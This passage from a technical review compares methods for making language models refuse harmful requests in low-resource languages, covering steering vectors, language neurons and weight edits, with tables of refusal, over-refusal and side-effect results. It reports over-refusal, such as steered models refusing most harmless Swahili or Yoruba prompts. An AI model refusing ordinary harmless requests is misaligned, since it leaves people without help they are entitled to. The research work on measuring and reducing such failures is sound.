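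The 64 examples mainly serve to set the classifier's threshold. One or two examples of each kind were often enough to improve its accuracy. Computing a new direction from the same few examples usually worked less well than keeping the high-resource direction and moving the threshold. This is consistent with the weakness of the Bashkir and Tajik directions.

The strength λ is the same in every language. It equals the upper quartile of the scores of harmful high-resource prompts minus the lower quartile of the scores of harmless ones. This is meant to raise a harmful Khmer prompt's score into the range of harmful English or German prompts. However, any prompt that starts above the harmless lower quartile ends up above the harmful upper quartile, level with the top-scoring quarter of harmful high-resource prompts. This is a strong push, and steering too strongly can make the text collapse.

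The extra computation slows the models by only 0.7% to 2.2%.

### Three methods compared

Aziz and colleagues compared their method with two earlier ones, which they refitted on the same data.

Conditional activation steering (CAST) also steers the model only on some prompts. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, designed it because an ordinary refusal vector affects every prompt. With such a vector, a small Qwen model refused to name two countries that use the euro. CAST compares the prompt's activations with a "condition vector" for harmful prompts and adds the refusal vector only if the similarity passes a threshold. In the original tests, CAST raised the refusal rate of the model Hermes 2 Pro from 19.3% to 83.3% on harmful prompts and only from 1.0% to 2.4% on harmless ones.

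In *AdaSteer*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025) vary the steering strength instead. They use one direction that encourages refusal and another that encourages compliance, and they set the strength of each from the prompt's position along it. They tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of the same versions and sizes. In over-refusal tests, the steered models answered between 91% and 98% of harmless prompts, compared with between 86% and 95% for the unsteered models.

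The next table shows selectivity in percentage points, averaged over the three models. All three methods use data from the ten high-resource languages and the 64 target-language examples.

| Language | Unsteered | New method | CAST | AdaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 45.6 | 63.9 | 45.3 | 26.1 |
| Amharic | 20.0 | 40.3 | 22.1 | −11.6 |
| Burmese | 34.8 | 53.0 | 33.9 | 9.4 |
| Khmer | 44.2 | 64.9 | 42.7 | 13.5 |
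| Sinhala | 42.4 | 62.5 | 36.8 | 6.7 |
| Yoruba | 17.0 | 42.3 | 20.8 | −3.5 |
| Mean | 34.0 | 54.5 | 33.6 | 6.8 |

The new method improves on the unsteered models in every language. CAST, the better of the two methods it was compared with, does no better on average than no steering. AdaSteer does much worse, and with it the models refuse harmless prompts more often than harmful ones in Amharic and Yoruba.

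Llama's results show how this happens. Each cell gives the percentage of harmful prompts refused, then the percentage of harmless prompts refused.

| Language | Unsteered | New method | CAST | AdaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 38.6 / 0.8 | 53.7 / 1.4 | 45.1 / 10.4 | 83.4 / 79.2 |
| Amharic | 9.8 / 7.0 | 32.3 / 8.4 | 26.4 / 18.8 | 93.2 / 84.2 |
| Burmese | 40.2 / 8.0 | 46.7 / 7.2 | 54.5 / 26.4 | 91.3 / 92.2 |
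| Khmer | 44.8 / 5.2 | 58.2 / 4.8 | 53.1 / 23.6 | 87.2 / 87.8 |
| Sinhala | 40.9 / 4.8 | 64.2 / 8.0 | 81.1 / 57.2 | 86.0 / 92.2 |
| Yoruba | 20.8 / 9.8 | 32.7 / 9.2 | 54.7 / 43.8 | 91.8 / 89.6 |

AdaSteer had the highest refusal rate on harmful Swahili prompts, but it also made Llama refuse most harmless ones. With AdaSteer, Llama refused about 477 of the 572 harmful prompts and 396 of the 500 harmless prompts, compared with about 307 and 7 with the new method. Selectivity, the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the rate on harmless ones, was therefore 83.4 − 79.2 = 4.2 points with AdaSteer and 53.7 − 1.4 = 52.3 with the new method. AdaSteer would make the model almost useless for ordinary questions in Swahili. The new method leaves the model usable, although it still fails to refuse nearly half of the harmful requests.

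The mean of 6.8 probably understates what AdaSteer can do. With the data its developers released, its mean selectivity in the same six languages was 29.4, still below that of the unsteered models. Zhao and colleagues also tuned AdaSteer's fitted strengths on validation data, whereas in this comparison CAST had validation data for tuning but AdaSteer had only training data. The refitted version may have failed because its strengths were badly set rather than because the method can't work in Swahili.

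### More over-refusal in some languages

The new method also increased refusals of harmless requests, from 9.9% to 12.7% averaged over models and languages. Most of the increase came from Qwen, whose rate rose from 13.5% to 20.2% across languages and from 11.6% to 25.6% in Sinhala. The rates for Gemma and Llama each rose by about one percentage point or less.

Yoruba is an outlier even without steering, and Qwen refused 48.6% of harmless Yoruba prompts with the new method. In some of these refusals, the model may have written that it was unsure of the language, as in the refusals Faruna found. Under the judge's instructions, a reply that clearly avoids the request counts as a refusal, whatever the reason.

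These refusal rates were measured on ordinary instructions, not borderline questions, and they depend on which model scores the replies. When Aziz and colleagues rescored the replies with another model, Qwen3Guard, Qwen's refusal rate on harmless Burmese prompts was 18.4 percentage points higher. Gemma's rate in Burmese differed by only 2.8 points.

The team also tested the method on harmful prompts in formal and colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. Native speakers had written or edited many of these prompts, and some concerned local matters such as regional separatism. The method raised the refusal rate from 6.0% to 68.1% in Qwen, from 14.9% to 88.7% in Gemma and from 16.2% to 60.4% in Llama, so the gains aren't limited to machine-translated prompts. Steering every prompt, without the classifier, added only another two to four percentage points, so using the classifier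 reduces safety only slightly on these prompts. The team did not report how often the models refused harmless prompts in this test.

### Why Llama became less safe without target-language examples

Aziz and colleagues also ran the method without any examples in the target language, so the threshold came only from prompts in high-resource languages. Mean selectivity still rose from 15.3 to 38.6 in Qwen and from 60.1 to 75.6 in Gemma, but it fell from 26.6 to 19.0 in Llama.

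Llama refused fewer harmful prompts in all six languages than it did without steering. In Khmer, the rate fell from 44.8% to 25.3%. Harmful prompts in low-resource languages have lower scores, so a threshold from high-resource languages can class many of them as harmless. The method then discourages refusal, including on harmful prompts that Llama would otherwise have refused, which may explain the drop. A version that steered only on prompts it classed as harmful would avoid this risk but wouldn't reduce needless refusals.

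With the 64 examples, Llama's selectivity rose to 41.5 and was higher than the unsteered model's in every language. The examples raised Qwen's and Gemma's selectivity by only about four points each.

Examples from another low-resource language are not always a good substitute for examples from the target language. Gemma's classifier had an F1 score (from 0 to 1) of 0.91 both in the language that supplied the examples and in the other five. Llama's scored 0.80 in that language and 0.63 in the others. A poorly placed threshold can reduce safety, so a team would need labelled prompts in each target language at least to check the result, even if the model turns out not to need them for calibration.

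### Two reasons why harmful requests still succeed

Even when steered with the 64 examples, the models failed to refuse about a third of the harmful prompts. In some cases the classifier had labelled the prompt harmless, so the method didn't add the direction. In others the classifier labelled the prompt correctly and the method added the direction, but the model still didn't refuse.

| Model | Classifier missed the prompt | Steered, but still no refusal |
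|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.2% | 67.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93.7% | 6.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.7% | 50.3% |

A better classifier would fix most of Gemma's remaining failures but only about a third of Qwen's. In Amharic, the classifier detected 83.6% of the harmful prompts given to Qwen, but Qwen refused only 32.2% of all the harmful prompts.

Not all of these non-refusals are harmful answers, because the judge is instructed to count garbled, irrelevant or wrong-language replies as non-refusals unless they clearly refuse. In the study by Oppong and colleagues, native speakers who read replies from unsteered models reported severe corruption of the Amharic script in Qwen2.5, along with switches into Chinese and Japanese. Qwen may therefore fail to refuse in Amharic partly because it can't write a readable refusal. Steering would not fix that, and stronger steering could make the text worse.

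### The capability test could hardly detect damage

Aziz and colleagues conclude that their method preserves utility, because scores on the Global-MMLU exam questions barely changed. The exam does not cover two of the six languages, Burmese and Khmer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before steering and, in brackets, the change in percentage points after steering.

| Language | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
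|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 26.9 (+0.9) | 28.9 (+1.2) | 34.5 (−0.1) |
| Amharic | 26.2 (0.0) | 23.1 (+0.1) | 30.3 (+0.5) |
| Sinhala | 28.0 (+0.2) | 27.7 (+1.2) | 33.4 (−0.3) |
| Yoruba | 27.9 (+0.5) | 23.0 (0.0) | 25.3 (0.0) |

The average score before steering was 27.9%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. If steering had destroyed all the knowledge the test measures, the average would have fallen by only about three points, and Gemma's average by less than one. Llama's scores in Swahili and Sinhala had the most room to fall, at 34.5% and 33.4%, and they fell by 0.1 and 0.3 points. Those two results are weak evidence against severe damage, and the other ten provide very little evidence either way.

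Gemma's scores are also surprisingly low. Without steering, it refused 86.2% of harmful Swahili prompts and 1.0% of harmless ones, so it clearly understands a good deal of Swahili. Its exam score of 28.9% may understate its ability because of how the team ran the test.

The exam is also a poor test of adding the direction, the part of the method most likely to damage the model's replies. Most exam questions are harmless, so the classifier should rarely add the direction to them. Any damage would appear mainly in replies to harmful prompts and to harmless prompts that the classifier mislabels.

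Faruna's capability test used 572 MMLU questions from the standard English exam, so the results don't show whether steering affects knowledge in Igala or Hausa. The models scored between 60% and 74%, well above guessing. In Faruna's summary, every loss is below 0.35 points, but the detailed results include a loss of 0.98 points for Mistral. Both figures are too small to distinguish from chance with this many questions.

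### Fluency and reply language went unmeasured

Aziz and colleagues don't measure fluency or the language of the reply in either the main text or the appendices, and neither can be inferred from the refusal rates. If steering turned a good Sinhala answer into nonsense or into English, the judge would still record a non-refusal, which counts in the method's favour on harmless prompts. An English refusal of a harmful Yoruba request also counts as a success, as it did in the RefusEU experiments. The team limited replies to 128 tokens, so any repetition that set in later would not appear.

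Comparing open-ended answers can reveal losses in quality that refusal counts miss. Zhao and colleagues compared steered replies with those of the original model on AlpacaEval, a set of general English instructions, where a win rate of 50% means equal quality. With CAST, Llama answered 95.0% of the harmless prompts in the over-refusal tests, slightly more than without steering, but its win rate was only 37.7%. With AdaSteer, the win rate was 50.0% for Llama and above 48% for the other two models. However, when AdaSteer was refitted, it made Llama refuse most harmless prompts in all six low-resource languages, so good results in English don't guarantee good results in languages such as Swahili or Khmer.

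## Steering vectors and language neurons: damage to text in other languages

Outside safety research, researchers have changed models' activations to make text more positive or negative, to improve answers to maths problems, or to find out which parts of a model handle which language. Some of them looked more closely at the resulting text than researchers working on refusal did. Their experiments show what damage changing activations can do, but not how often a refusal vector would cause it.

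### A sentiment vector that breaks the text

In *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages*, Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026) steered three small base models, Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B. They computed each vector as the difference between mean activations on very pleasant and very unpleasant words, using the same difference-of-means method as for a refusal direction. One vector came from English words alone, and the other from word lists in 11 languages, including German, Chinese, Indonesian, Basque, Hausa, Javanese and Sundanese.

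The models then continued neutral sentences, such as one about someone turning on a computer. The team tried three strengths (0.5, 0.75 and 1.0) in English, German, Chinese, Indonesian and Javanese. With the English vector, text in several other languages began to collapse at 0.75, and collapse was widespread at 1.0, especially in Qwen and Llama. In one Javanese example, Llama wrote "Not. I." over and over, and Qwen repeated the syllable "Dak".

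The models could usually withstand stronger steering with the multilingual vector than with the English one. The multilingual vector worked best at a strength of 0.75 in Gemma and Qwen and 1.0 in Llama, whereas the English vector worked best at 0.5 in all three. But Gemma tended to collapse at 1.0 with the multilingual vector too, mainly in languages with less data.

Laurent and colleagues think vector length explains the difference. The English vector is longer than the multilingual one, so the same strength setting shifts the model's activations further. They also built a vector from Javanese words alone, which was the shortest in every model. In Llama its length was below 5, while the Chinese vector's was about 24 and the English vector was nearly as long. They infer that Javanese occupies a smaller region of the model's activations, and that a shift sized for English moves the activations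 outside that region.

This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. The length of a sentiment vector measures how far apart pleasant and unpleasant words lie, not how much disturbance the language can take. The one control experiment measured the share of continuations with both the right sentiment and the right language, not collapse. When the team shortened the English vector to the length of the multilingual one and steered Gemma in Hausa, that share rose from 54.6% to 56.1%, compared with 58.9% for the multilingual vector. Whether the shortened vector would also avoid collapse at 1.0 remains untested.

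Text that didn't collapse could still be in the wrong language. At the best settings for the multilingual vector, between 33.5% and 64.5% of the Javanese continuations were in Javanese, depending on the model, and just under half of the Sundanese ones were in Sundanese. There are no comparable figures for the unsteered models, so they may have been almost as inconsistent. The team did not measure perplexity or fluency.

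### Steering with almost no change in perplexity

*Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (Kirtane and Huang, 2026) seems to show the opposite. Kirtane and Huang gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct six worked maths problems in English, followed by a new problem in another language. To make the English examples more useful for the new problem, they added a vector to the activations for the prompt. The vector was the average activation on text in the target language minus the average on the same text in English. Average accuracy across 12 languages rose from 61.0% to 65.9%.

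The steered and unsteered replies were both scored with the unsteered model to check for side effects. Steered replies had on average 1.009 times the perplexity of unsteered ones. The ratio ranged from 0.994 in Japanese to 1.031 in Basque and French.

This is weak evidence about fluency in those 12 languages. The reasoning in the worked examples is all in English, even when the question is in another language, so the replies were probably in English too. The model also picked its most probable next token at every step, which keeps perplexity close to 1 (it averaged 1.24 without steering), and repetitive text would lower it further. For each language, Kirtane and Huang chose the layer, strength and position that gave the most correct answers on a separate set of questions, which would have ruled out settings that broke the text.

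The Japanese figure is also odd. No setting had improved Japanese accuracy, so the method should have left the model unsteered for Japanese, and the ratio should have been exactly 1. If a difference of 0.6% can arise without steering, an average change of 0.9% is weak evidence that steering had an effect.

With one setting for all languages, average accuracy rose to 63.0%, but accuracy fell from 77.4% to 70.2% in Spanish, from 57.1% to 53.6% in Bengali and from 71.4% to 67.9% in Russian. Each language had only 84 test questions, so the Spanish drop was six answers and could be partly due to chance.

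### Vectors for other languages made English worse

In *Improving Multilingual Language Models by Aligning Representations through Steering*, Mahmoud, Semage and colleagues (2025) trained vectors that shift a model's activations for other languages, such as Thai, towards its activations for English. The vectors improved results in those languages. To test their effect on English, the researchers applied the same vectors to English maths problems, which needed no shift. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

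| Vector built for | Llama-2-7B | Aya-23-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0 | 43.2 |
| Spanish | 31.6 | 42.0 |
| German | 26.8 | 39.2 |
| French | 26.4 | 41.2 |
| Russian | 28.0 | 34.4 |
| Japanese | 24.8 | 40.8 |
| Chinese | 25.6 | 41.6 |
| Swahili | 26.8 | – |
| Bengali | 30.8 | – |
| Thai | 28.8 | – |

All 15 scores are below the baseline. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the damage grows with the distance between a language and English in the model's activations, but their figures support this only loosely. In Llama, the Bengali vector lowered the score by 1.2 points and the German one by 5.2, although German is much closer to English by the study's own measure. The average score was 28.3% with the Spanish, German and French vectors and 28.8% with the Swahili, Bengali and Thai ones. In Aya, the Russian vector did by far the most damage, and the Chinese vector did less than the German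 one.

Kirtane and Huang also steered each language with the vector built for the most distant language. Average accuracy was 62.1%, slightly above the 61.0% without steering, and random vectors gave 62.4%. But they again used separate questions to pick the best setting for each case, which would hide most of the damage that a fixed setting might cause. Even with this selection, the Chinese vector lowered accuracy in Basque from 32.1% to 27.4%.

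### Strength, layers and number of units

The two teams steered very differently, which helps explain why one 2026 study found a collapse and the other found near-constant perplexity.

| | Laurent and colleagues | Kirtane and Huang |
|---|---|---|
| Strengths tried | 0.5 to 1.0 | 0.5 to 3.0 |
| Layers steered at once | All 28 to 36 in the strength test | One |
| Units steered | A selected few per layer | All in the layer |
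| Timing | Every step while the model writes | The prompt only |
| Result | Collapse from 0.75 with the English vector | Perplexity 0.9% higher |

The strengths aren't comparable because each one multiplies a vector of a different length. In the sentiment study, the full vectors had lengths above 10,000 in Gemma's middle layers but never above about 25 in Llama. A strength of 1.0 therefore means different things in different models, and possibly in different languages.

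Timing may matter more. If steering continues while the model writes, it can produce a wrong word that the model must then build on, so errors can accumulate. If steering is confined to the prompt, the model may recover once it starts to write. The refusal method of Aziz and colleagues steers during writing, so in this respect the sentiment results are the better guide to its risks. However, their method steers only one layer, and its vector comes from ten languages rather than English alone.

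The choice of layer also affects the quality of the text. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) tested this by making Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B write translations and summaries in a language other than that of the prompt. At each layer, the study built a vector for each of 21 languages, calculated how strongly the vectors correlate with one another, and took

f = λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ₂₁)

where the λs are the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix and λ₁ is the largest. The value f is the share of the variation that lies along a single direction. If all 21 vectors were identical, f would be 1. If they were unrelated, it would be 1/21, or about 0.05.

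The study predicted that steering would work best at layers where f is about 0.5, because the languages there have enough in common for the model to write well but still differ enough for a vector to pick one out. The prediction held fairly well. Layers 13 to 15 in Llama and layers 14 and 23 in Gemma gave the best balance between reaching the intended language and preserving text quality. But when the vector was for the language the prompt already used, Llama's results improved as the layer got later, while Gemma did better in early layers. The best layer may therefore depend on whether the aim is to switch languages or stay in the same one. The study acknowledges that the 0.5 cut-off is a convention.

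The study built its vectors with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's activations as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, so that each number stands for something more specific. Autoencoders trained on Wikipedia in 21 languages gave better control and better text than ones trained on English Wikipedia alone. The advantage was clear in Gemma and smaller in Llama.

Laurent and colleagues first added the English vector to every unit in five layers. Even at low strengths, the models produced nonsense, Qwen in Indonesian and German at 0.2 and Llama in English at 0.5, so the mismatch between languages can't be the only cause. The team then steered only the units that a classifier had found useful for telling pleasant words from unpleasant ones, and the text became readable.

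The improvement may come from weaker steering rather than from steering fewer units, because dropping the other units also shortened the vector by about 90% or more. The choice of units does affect how well steering works. In a test of 100 Hausa continuations, steering the selected units produced the right sentiment in the right language 56% of the time, compared with 16% for an equal number of random units in the same layers.

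### Finding language neurons by entropy

If damage depends on which units an intervention touches, one way to protect other languages would be to change only units that belong to the target language. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced a widely used method for finding them. They ran Wikipedia text in seven languages through Llama 2 and recorded how often each neuron was active, meaning that its activation was above zero. Suppose a neuron is active on a fraction pₖ of the tokens in language k. Dividing each pₖ by their sum gives shares qₖ that add up to 1. The entropy of the neuron is

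H = −Σ qₖ log qₖ

Entropy is low when one language has most of the activity and high when the activity is even. Here are four invented neurons and three languages, using natural logarithms:

| Neuron | Active on Chinese | Japanese | French | Shares | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.64 |
| B | 72% | 72% | 16% | 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 | 0.95 |
| C | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.10 |
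| D | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.64 |

Neuron A is active mainly in Chinese, neuron B in both Chinese and Japanese, and neuron C about equally in every language. Neuron D has the same entropy as A but is rarely active. Tang and colleagues kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, then excluded neurons like D by requiring a minimum activity in at least one language. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 the minimum was 51.5%, which A would pass and D would fail.

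The method found about 23,000 language neurons in that model. The counts for the seven languages add up to about 34,500, so each neuron belongs to one and a half languages on average. English had 836, while every other language had about 5,000 or 6,000. Most of the neurons are in the first few and last few layers, where the model processes input words and produces output words, and very few are in the middle layers.

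### Damage from switching them off

Tang and colleagues set the neurons of one language at a time to zero. Perplexity rose mainly in that language, which is the study's best-known result. The main exception was Chinese and Japanese, which share about a quarter of their neurons. Switching off either language's neurons also damaged the other language. As the team switched off more French neurons, Spanish got worse too.

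A second test in the same study showed much wider damage. The 70-billion-parameter model answered open-ended questions, and GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10.

| Neurons switched off | Chinese | Japanese | French | Spanish | Vietnamese | Indonesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 2.86 | 4.19 | 3.51 | 3.70 | 4.16 |
| Random | 4.18 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.35 | 3.53 | 4.42 |
| Chinese | 2.46 | 2.31 | 3.56 | 2.96 | 3.64 | 3.56 |
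| Japanese | 3.21 | 1.84 | 3.69 | 3.07 | 3.49 | 3.37 |
| French | 3.69 | 2.76 | 2.50 | 2.29 | 3.01 | 3.59 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 2.01 | 3.14 | 3.34 |
| Vietnamese | 3.93 | 2.74 | 3.19 | 2.49 | 2.74 | 3.59 |
| Indonesian | 3.67 | 2.80 | 3.10 | 2.67 | 3.21 | 2.84 |

Switching off the Spanish neurons hurt French almost as much as switching off the French ones did. Switching off the Vietnamese neurons lowered scores by 0.96 points in Vietnamese, 1.00 in French and 1.02 in Spanish, so the damage wasn't concentrated in Vietnamese. Perplexity on Wikipedia text had suggested a much clearer separation between languages. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts existing text, whereas the questions required the model to write its own.

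Switching off one language's neurons tended to do more damage to languages that share its writing system. French, Spanish, Vietnamese and Indonesian all use the Latin alphabet, and switching off the neurons of one lowered the score of another by 0.87 points on average. Between these four and Chinese or Japanese, the average loss was 0.42. French and Spanish are closely related, but without that pair the average for the Latin-alphabet languages is still 0.77, and the remaining pairs are unrelated languages with very different grammars.

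In one example printed in the paper, the model answered in a mixture of English sentences and Traditional Chinese characters after its neurons for Simplified Chinese were switched off. At least some of these neurons therefore seem to track spelling and characters more than grammar. This evidence is tentative, because switching off random neurons also moved scores by up to 0.26 points, and Indonesian scores fell more when the Japanese neurons were switched off than when the French or Vietnamese ones were.

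### Neurons that several languages use

Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?*, argued that dividing neurons into language neurons and general neurons is too crude. They studied two 7-billion-parameter maths models in ten languages, and classed a neuron as specific if one language activates it strongly, shared if two to nine do, and general if all ten do.

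In the model studied most closely, a language other than English had on average 613 neurons specific to it and 2,006 shared with other languages. More than three quarters of the neurons that someone editing the model might assign to a language such as German therefore also serve at least one other language.

Switching off both the language-specific and the shared neurons for one language lowered maths accuracy in that language more than switching off the language-specific ones alone. The shared neurons may contribute to maths accuracy, but the larger drop could also come from switching off about four times as many neurons. The team saw no significant damage to other languages, and suggests that each language shares its neurons fairly evenly with many others, so none loses much.

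That looks better than the 2024 scores for open questions, but the tests differ. Zhang and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the number was right and the text was in the right language, so a clumsier French explanation would still pass if it ended with the right number. They also chose the neurons using answers to maths problems, which use a narrow range of words. Their results are good evidence that reasoning still works in the other languages, but weaker evidence that the writing is still fluent.

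English behaved differently in both studies. Zhang and colleagues found 46 neurons specific to English and 603 that it shares with some other languages, but switching them off had almost no effect on the model's English. They suspect that English relies mostly on neurons that all ten languages use, which they classify as general. If so, this method couldn't be used to change a model in English alone, because changing those neurons would also affect the other nine languages.

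### Amplifying neurons

Raising the activity of language neurons can stop a model from replying in the wrong language. Tang and colleagues raised the activity of the neurons for the prompt's language to its average level on text in that language.

| | Chinese | French | Spanish | Vietnamese | Indonesian | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies in the right language (%) | 87 → 99 | 73 → 90 | 81 → 93 | 60 → 97 | 40 → 99 | 79 → 100 |
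| Quality score (1 to 10) | 4.30 → 4.57 | 4.19 → 4.35 | 3.51 → 4.02 | 3.70 → 3.57 | 4.16 → 4.28 | 2.86 → 2.91 |

Amplifying the Indonesian neurons raised the share of Indonesian prompts answered in Indonesian from 40% to 99%. The quality score fell only in Vietnamese, by less than the random variation in the earlier test. The experiment used base models from 2023. It amplified each language's neurons only on prompts in that language, so it doesn't show how leaving the Indonesian neurons amplified would affect replies to French prompts.

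Better control over the reply language has not reliably improved task performance. According to Kirtane and Huang, earlier interventions on language neurons either lowered task accuracy or were not tested for their effect on it. Their own steering vectors sometimes failed to transfer to other datasets. Vectors computed from one set of maths problems gave Qwen2.5-7B no average gain on another set. Vectors from that second set lowered the model's accuracy on a test of logical inference from 75.2% to 74.0%.

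### Which languages are likely to be hit together

A steering vector made for one language does almost nothing by itself to limit its effect to that language. In the sentiment study, the English and Javanese vectors were nearly parallel in all three models, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.91 (identical directions have a similarity of 1). Refusal directions are similarly close across languages. Developers therefore have to switch the vector off for prompts in other languages, which requires reliably recognising the language of each prompt. This is harder when people mix languages.

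Changes to neurons can have narrower effects, because some neurons serve mainly one language. But most of a language's neurons are shared with other languages, so switching them off can also damage text in languages that aren't closely related.

Which other languages an intervention damages may depend on the layer it changes. Kirtane and Huang compared their language vectors at layer 10 of the 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. The closest pair was Hindi and Urdu, which are very similar when spoken but use different scripts. Catalan and Galician came next. Japanese and Chinese, which share many characters, were about six times as far apart as Hindi and Urdu. *Multilingual Steering by Design* also found that vectors for languages of the same family correlate strongly at the layers it recommends. Language neurons are mostly in the first and last layers, where a shared script seems to matter more. Changing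 the middle layers is therefore more likely to affect related languages, while changing layers near either end is more likely to affect languages with the same script, though no experiment has tested this directly.

The effects of training spread across languages even more widely than those of editing single neurons. Zhang and colleagues trained one of their models to bring its Chinese and German maths answers closer to its English ones. Accuracy also rose in languages left out of the training, from 59.2% to 71.2% in Russian and from 50.4% to 59.2% in Swahili. The number of shared neurons grew by an average of 205 in the left-out languages, almost as much as the 232 in Chinese and German. These side effects were helpful, but harmful ones could spread the same way.

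A team that changes a model for Spanish should therefore test it in French, which is closely related, and also in Vietnamese and Indonesian. The test should include open-ended writing, since much of the damage appeared when the model wrote its own answers but not in its perplexity or maths scores.

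## Editing or tuning a small share of the weights

When Neuwinger and colleagues trained four models to be safer in 44 languages, the models also got worse at maths. Changing only a few of the weights might limit such damage. Some researchers have changed the parts of a model that one language relies on, and others have changed parts that several languages share. Neither approach fully separates languages, because most of the neurons used for one language are also used for others.

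### Soteria edits the attention heads that a language relies on

Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2025), in *Soteria*, make a separate edit for each language, in four steps.

1. Translate five simple tasks into the language, such as naming capitals, giving antonyms and sorting news headlines.
2. Show the model examples with shuffled answers, which make it likely to get the next question wrong. Replace one attention head's output with its average output on correct examples, and measure how much more probable the right answer becomes. Repeat this for every head and keep those with the largest effect.
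3. Fine-tune a copy of the model on harmful answers, and subtract the original weights from the copy's weights. The difference approximates what makes the copy harmful.
4. Subtract a multiple of that difference from the original model, but only in the output weights of the chosen heads.

The second step involves no harmful text, although Banerjee and colleagues describe the chosen heads as the ones most responsible for harmful text in each language. A head gets a high score for Bengali because it helps the model answer ordinary questions in Bengali. The method therefore edits the heads where changes seem most likely to damage the model's ability in the language.

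The edit changes about 3% of the weights in an eight-billion-parameter model, but it covers 512 of the model's 1,024 attention heads. Even two sets of 512 heads chosen at random would share about 256, so an edit for Bengali probably also changes many heads that the model uses for Hindi. In Llama 3.1 8B, the strongest heads for Tamil, Telugu and Bengali are in the last few layers, close to the model's output.

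The team tested four models in five high-resource languages (English, Chinese, German, French and Spanish), four medium-resource ones (Arabic, Thai, Bulgarian and Hindi) and three low-resource ones (Tamil, Bengali and Telugu). They also tried a variant that makes one edit for all 12 languages, using heads that rank highly in at least three quarters of them. The table gives attack success rates (%) on XSafety, a multilingual set of unsafe prompts, averaged over the 12 languages.

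| Model | Before | Separate edit per language | One edit for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.8 | 5.5 | 6.9 |
| Qwen2 7B | 5.3 | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.9 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Phi 3.5 mini | 7.0 | 3.9 | 4.5 |

Separate edits did slightly better in three of the four models. In Llama, they cut the share of harmful answers from 11.0% to 3.8% in high-resource languages and from 12.3% to 7.7% in low-resource ones.

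On XThreatBench, the team's own benchmark, the single edit made Phi 3.5 less safe in five of the 12 languages, and attack success in Thai rose from 5% to 16%. Banerjee and colleagues nevertheless write that the edit lowered attack success in every language they tested.

Soteria's developers ran only two tests for side effects, the MMLU exam questions and TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. No score fell by more than 0.1 points. They don't mention translating either test, and both were written in English, so the scores probably don't show how well the models handle Tamil or Bengali. The method also produces a different edited model for each language, yet they report only one pair of scores per base model. The review by Lemofouet and colleagues credits Soteria with preserving "language quality", which neither test measures.

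### Sparse weight editing protects a sample of harmless prompts

In *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, Liang, Wang and Wang (2026) build protection for harmless prompts into the edit itself. They first look for neurons that are much more active on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. These safety neurons overlap less between low-resource languages and English than among high-resource languages, so amplifying the English ones works unevenly across languages. The edit is instead meant to make the neurons respond to harmful prompts in other languages more as they do in English.

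The method chooses the change in weights, ΔW, that minimises

‖X_harm ΔW − D‖² + γ‖X_safe ΔW‖² + λ‖ΔW‖²

X_harm contains the activations that enter the layer on harmful prompts in low-resource languages. D is the gap between the neurons' current response to those prompts and their response in English, so the first term is small when the edit closes the gap. X_safe contains the activations on harmless prompts. If X_safe ΔW is zero, the edited neurons respond to those prompts as before. The third term keeps the edit small.

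The second term is a penalty weighted by γ, so it doesn't guarantee that harmless prompts are unaffected. It also protects only prompts similar to those in the sample. Liang and colleagues took their harmless prompts from a collection of reasoning questions, so the edit should have little effect on answers to maths problems, which they used to test it. It may have more effect on responses to a request for a condolence letter or a question about killing weeds.

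The study tested seven small models in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Japanese, Thai, Indonesian, Bengali and Hebrew. The next table gives percentages before and after the edit. MGSM contains translated school maths problems, and M-MMLU is a multilingual version of the MMLU exam questions.

| Model | Unsafe answers | MGSM | M-MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 28.3 → 17.5 | 18.6 → 18.4 | 26.5 → 27.2 |
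| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.7 → 6.5 | 32.8 → 32.8 | 37.1 → 37.0 |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 60.9 → 47.7 | 7.8 → 5.3 | 32.7 → 31.0 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 21.4 → 9.8 | 21.0 → 20.3 | 41.6 → 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 24.6 → 13.0 | 27.5 → 25.1 | 41.6 → 41.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 25.7 → 8.9 | 31.0 → 30.9 | 47.2 → 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.3 → 5.0 | 32.0 → 31.6 | 49.4 → 49.2 |

Most of the losses are small. The clearest exceptions are Qwen2 0.5B, which lost about a third of its few correct maths answers, and Qwen2.5 3B, which lost 2.3 points on the exam.

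The safety gains were uneven across languages. In Hebrew, both Llama models became slightly less safe, with unsafe answers rising from 109 to 115 out of 313 in the 1B model and from 39 to 46 in the 3B model. After the edit, Qwen2.5 3B still gave unsafe answers to 112 of the 313 Bengali prompts, half of its unsafe answers across all languages.

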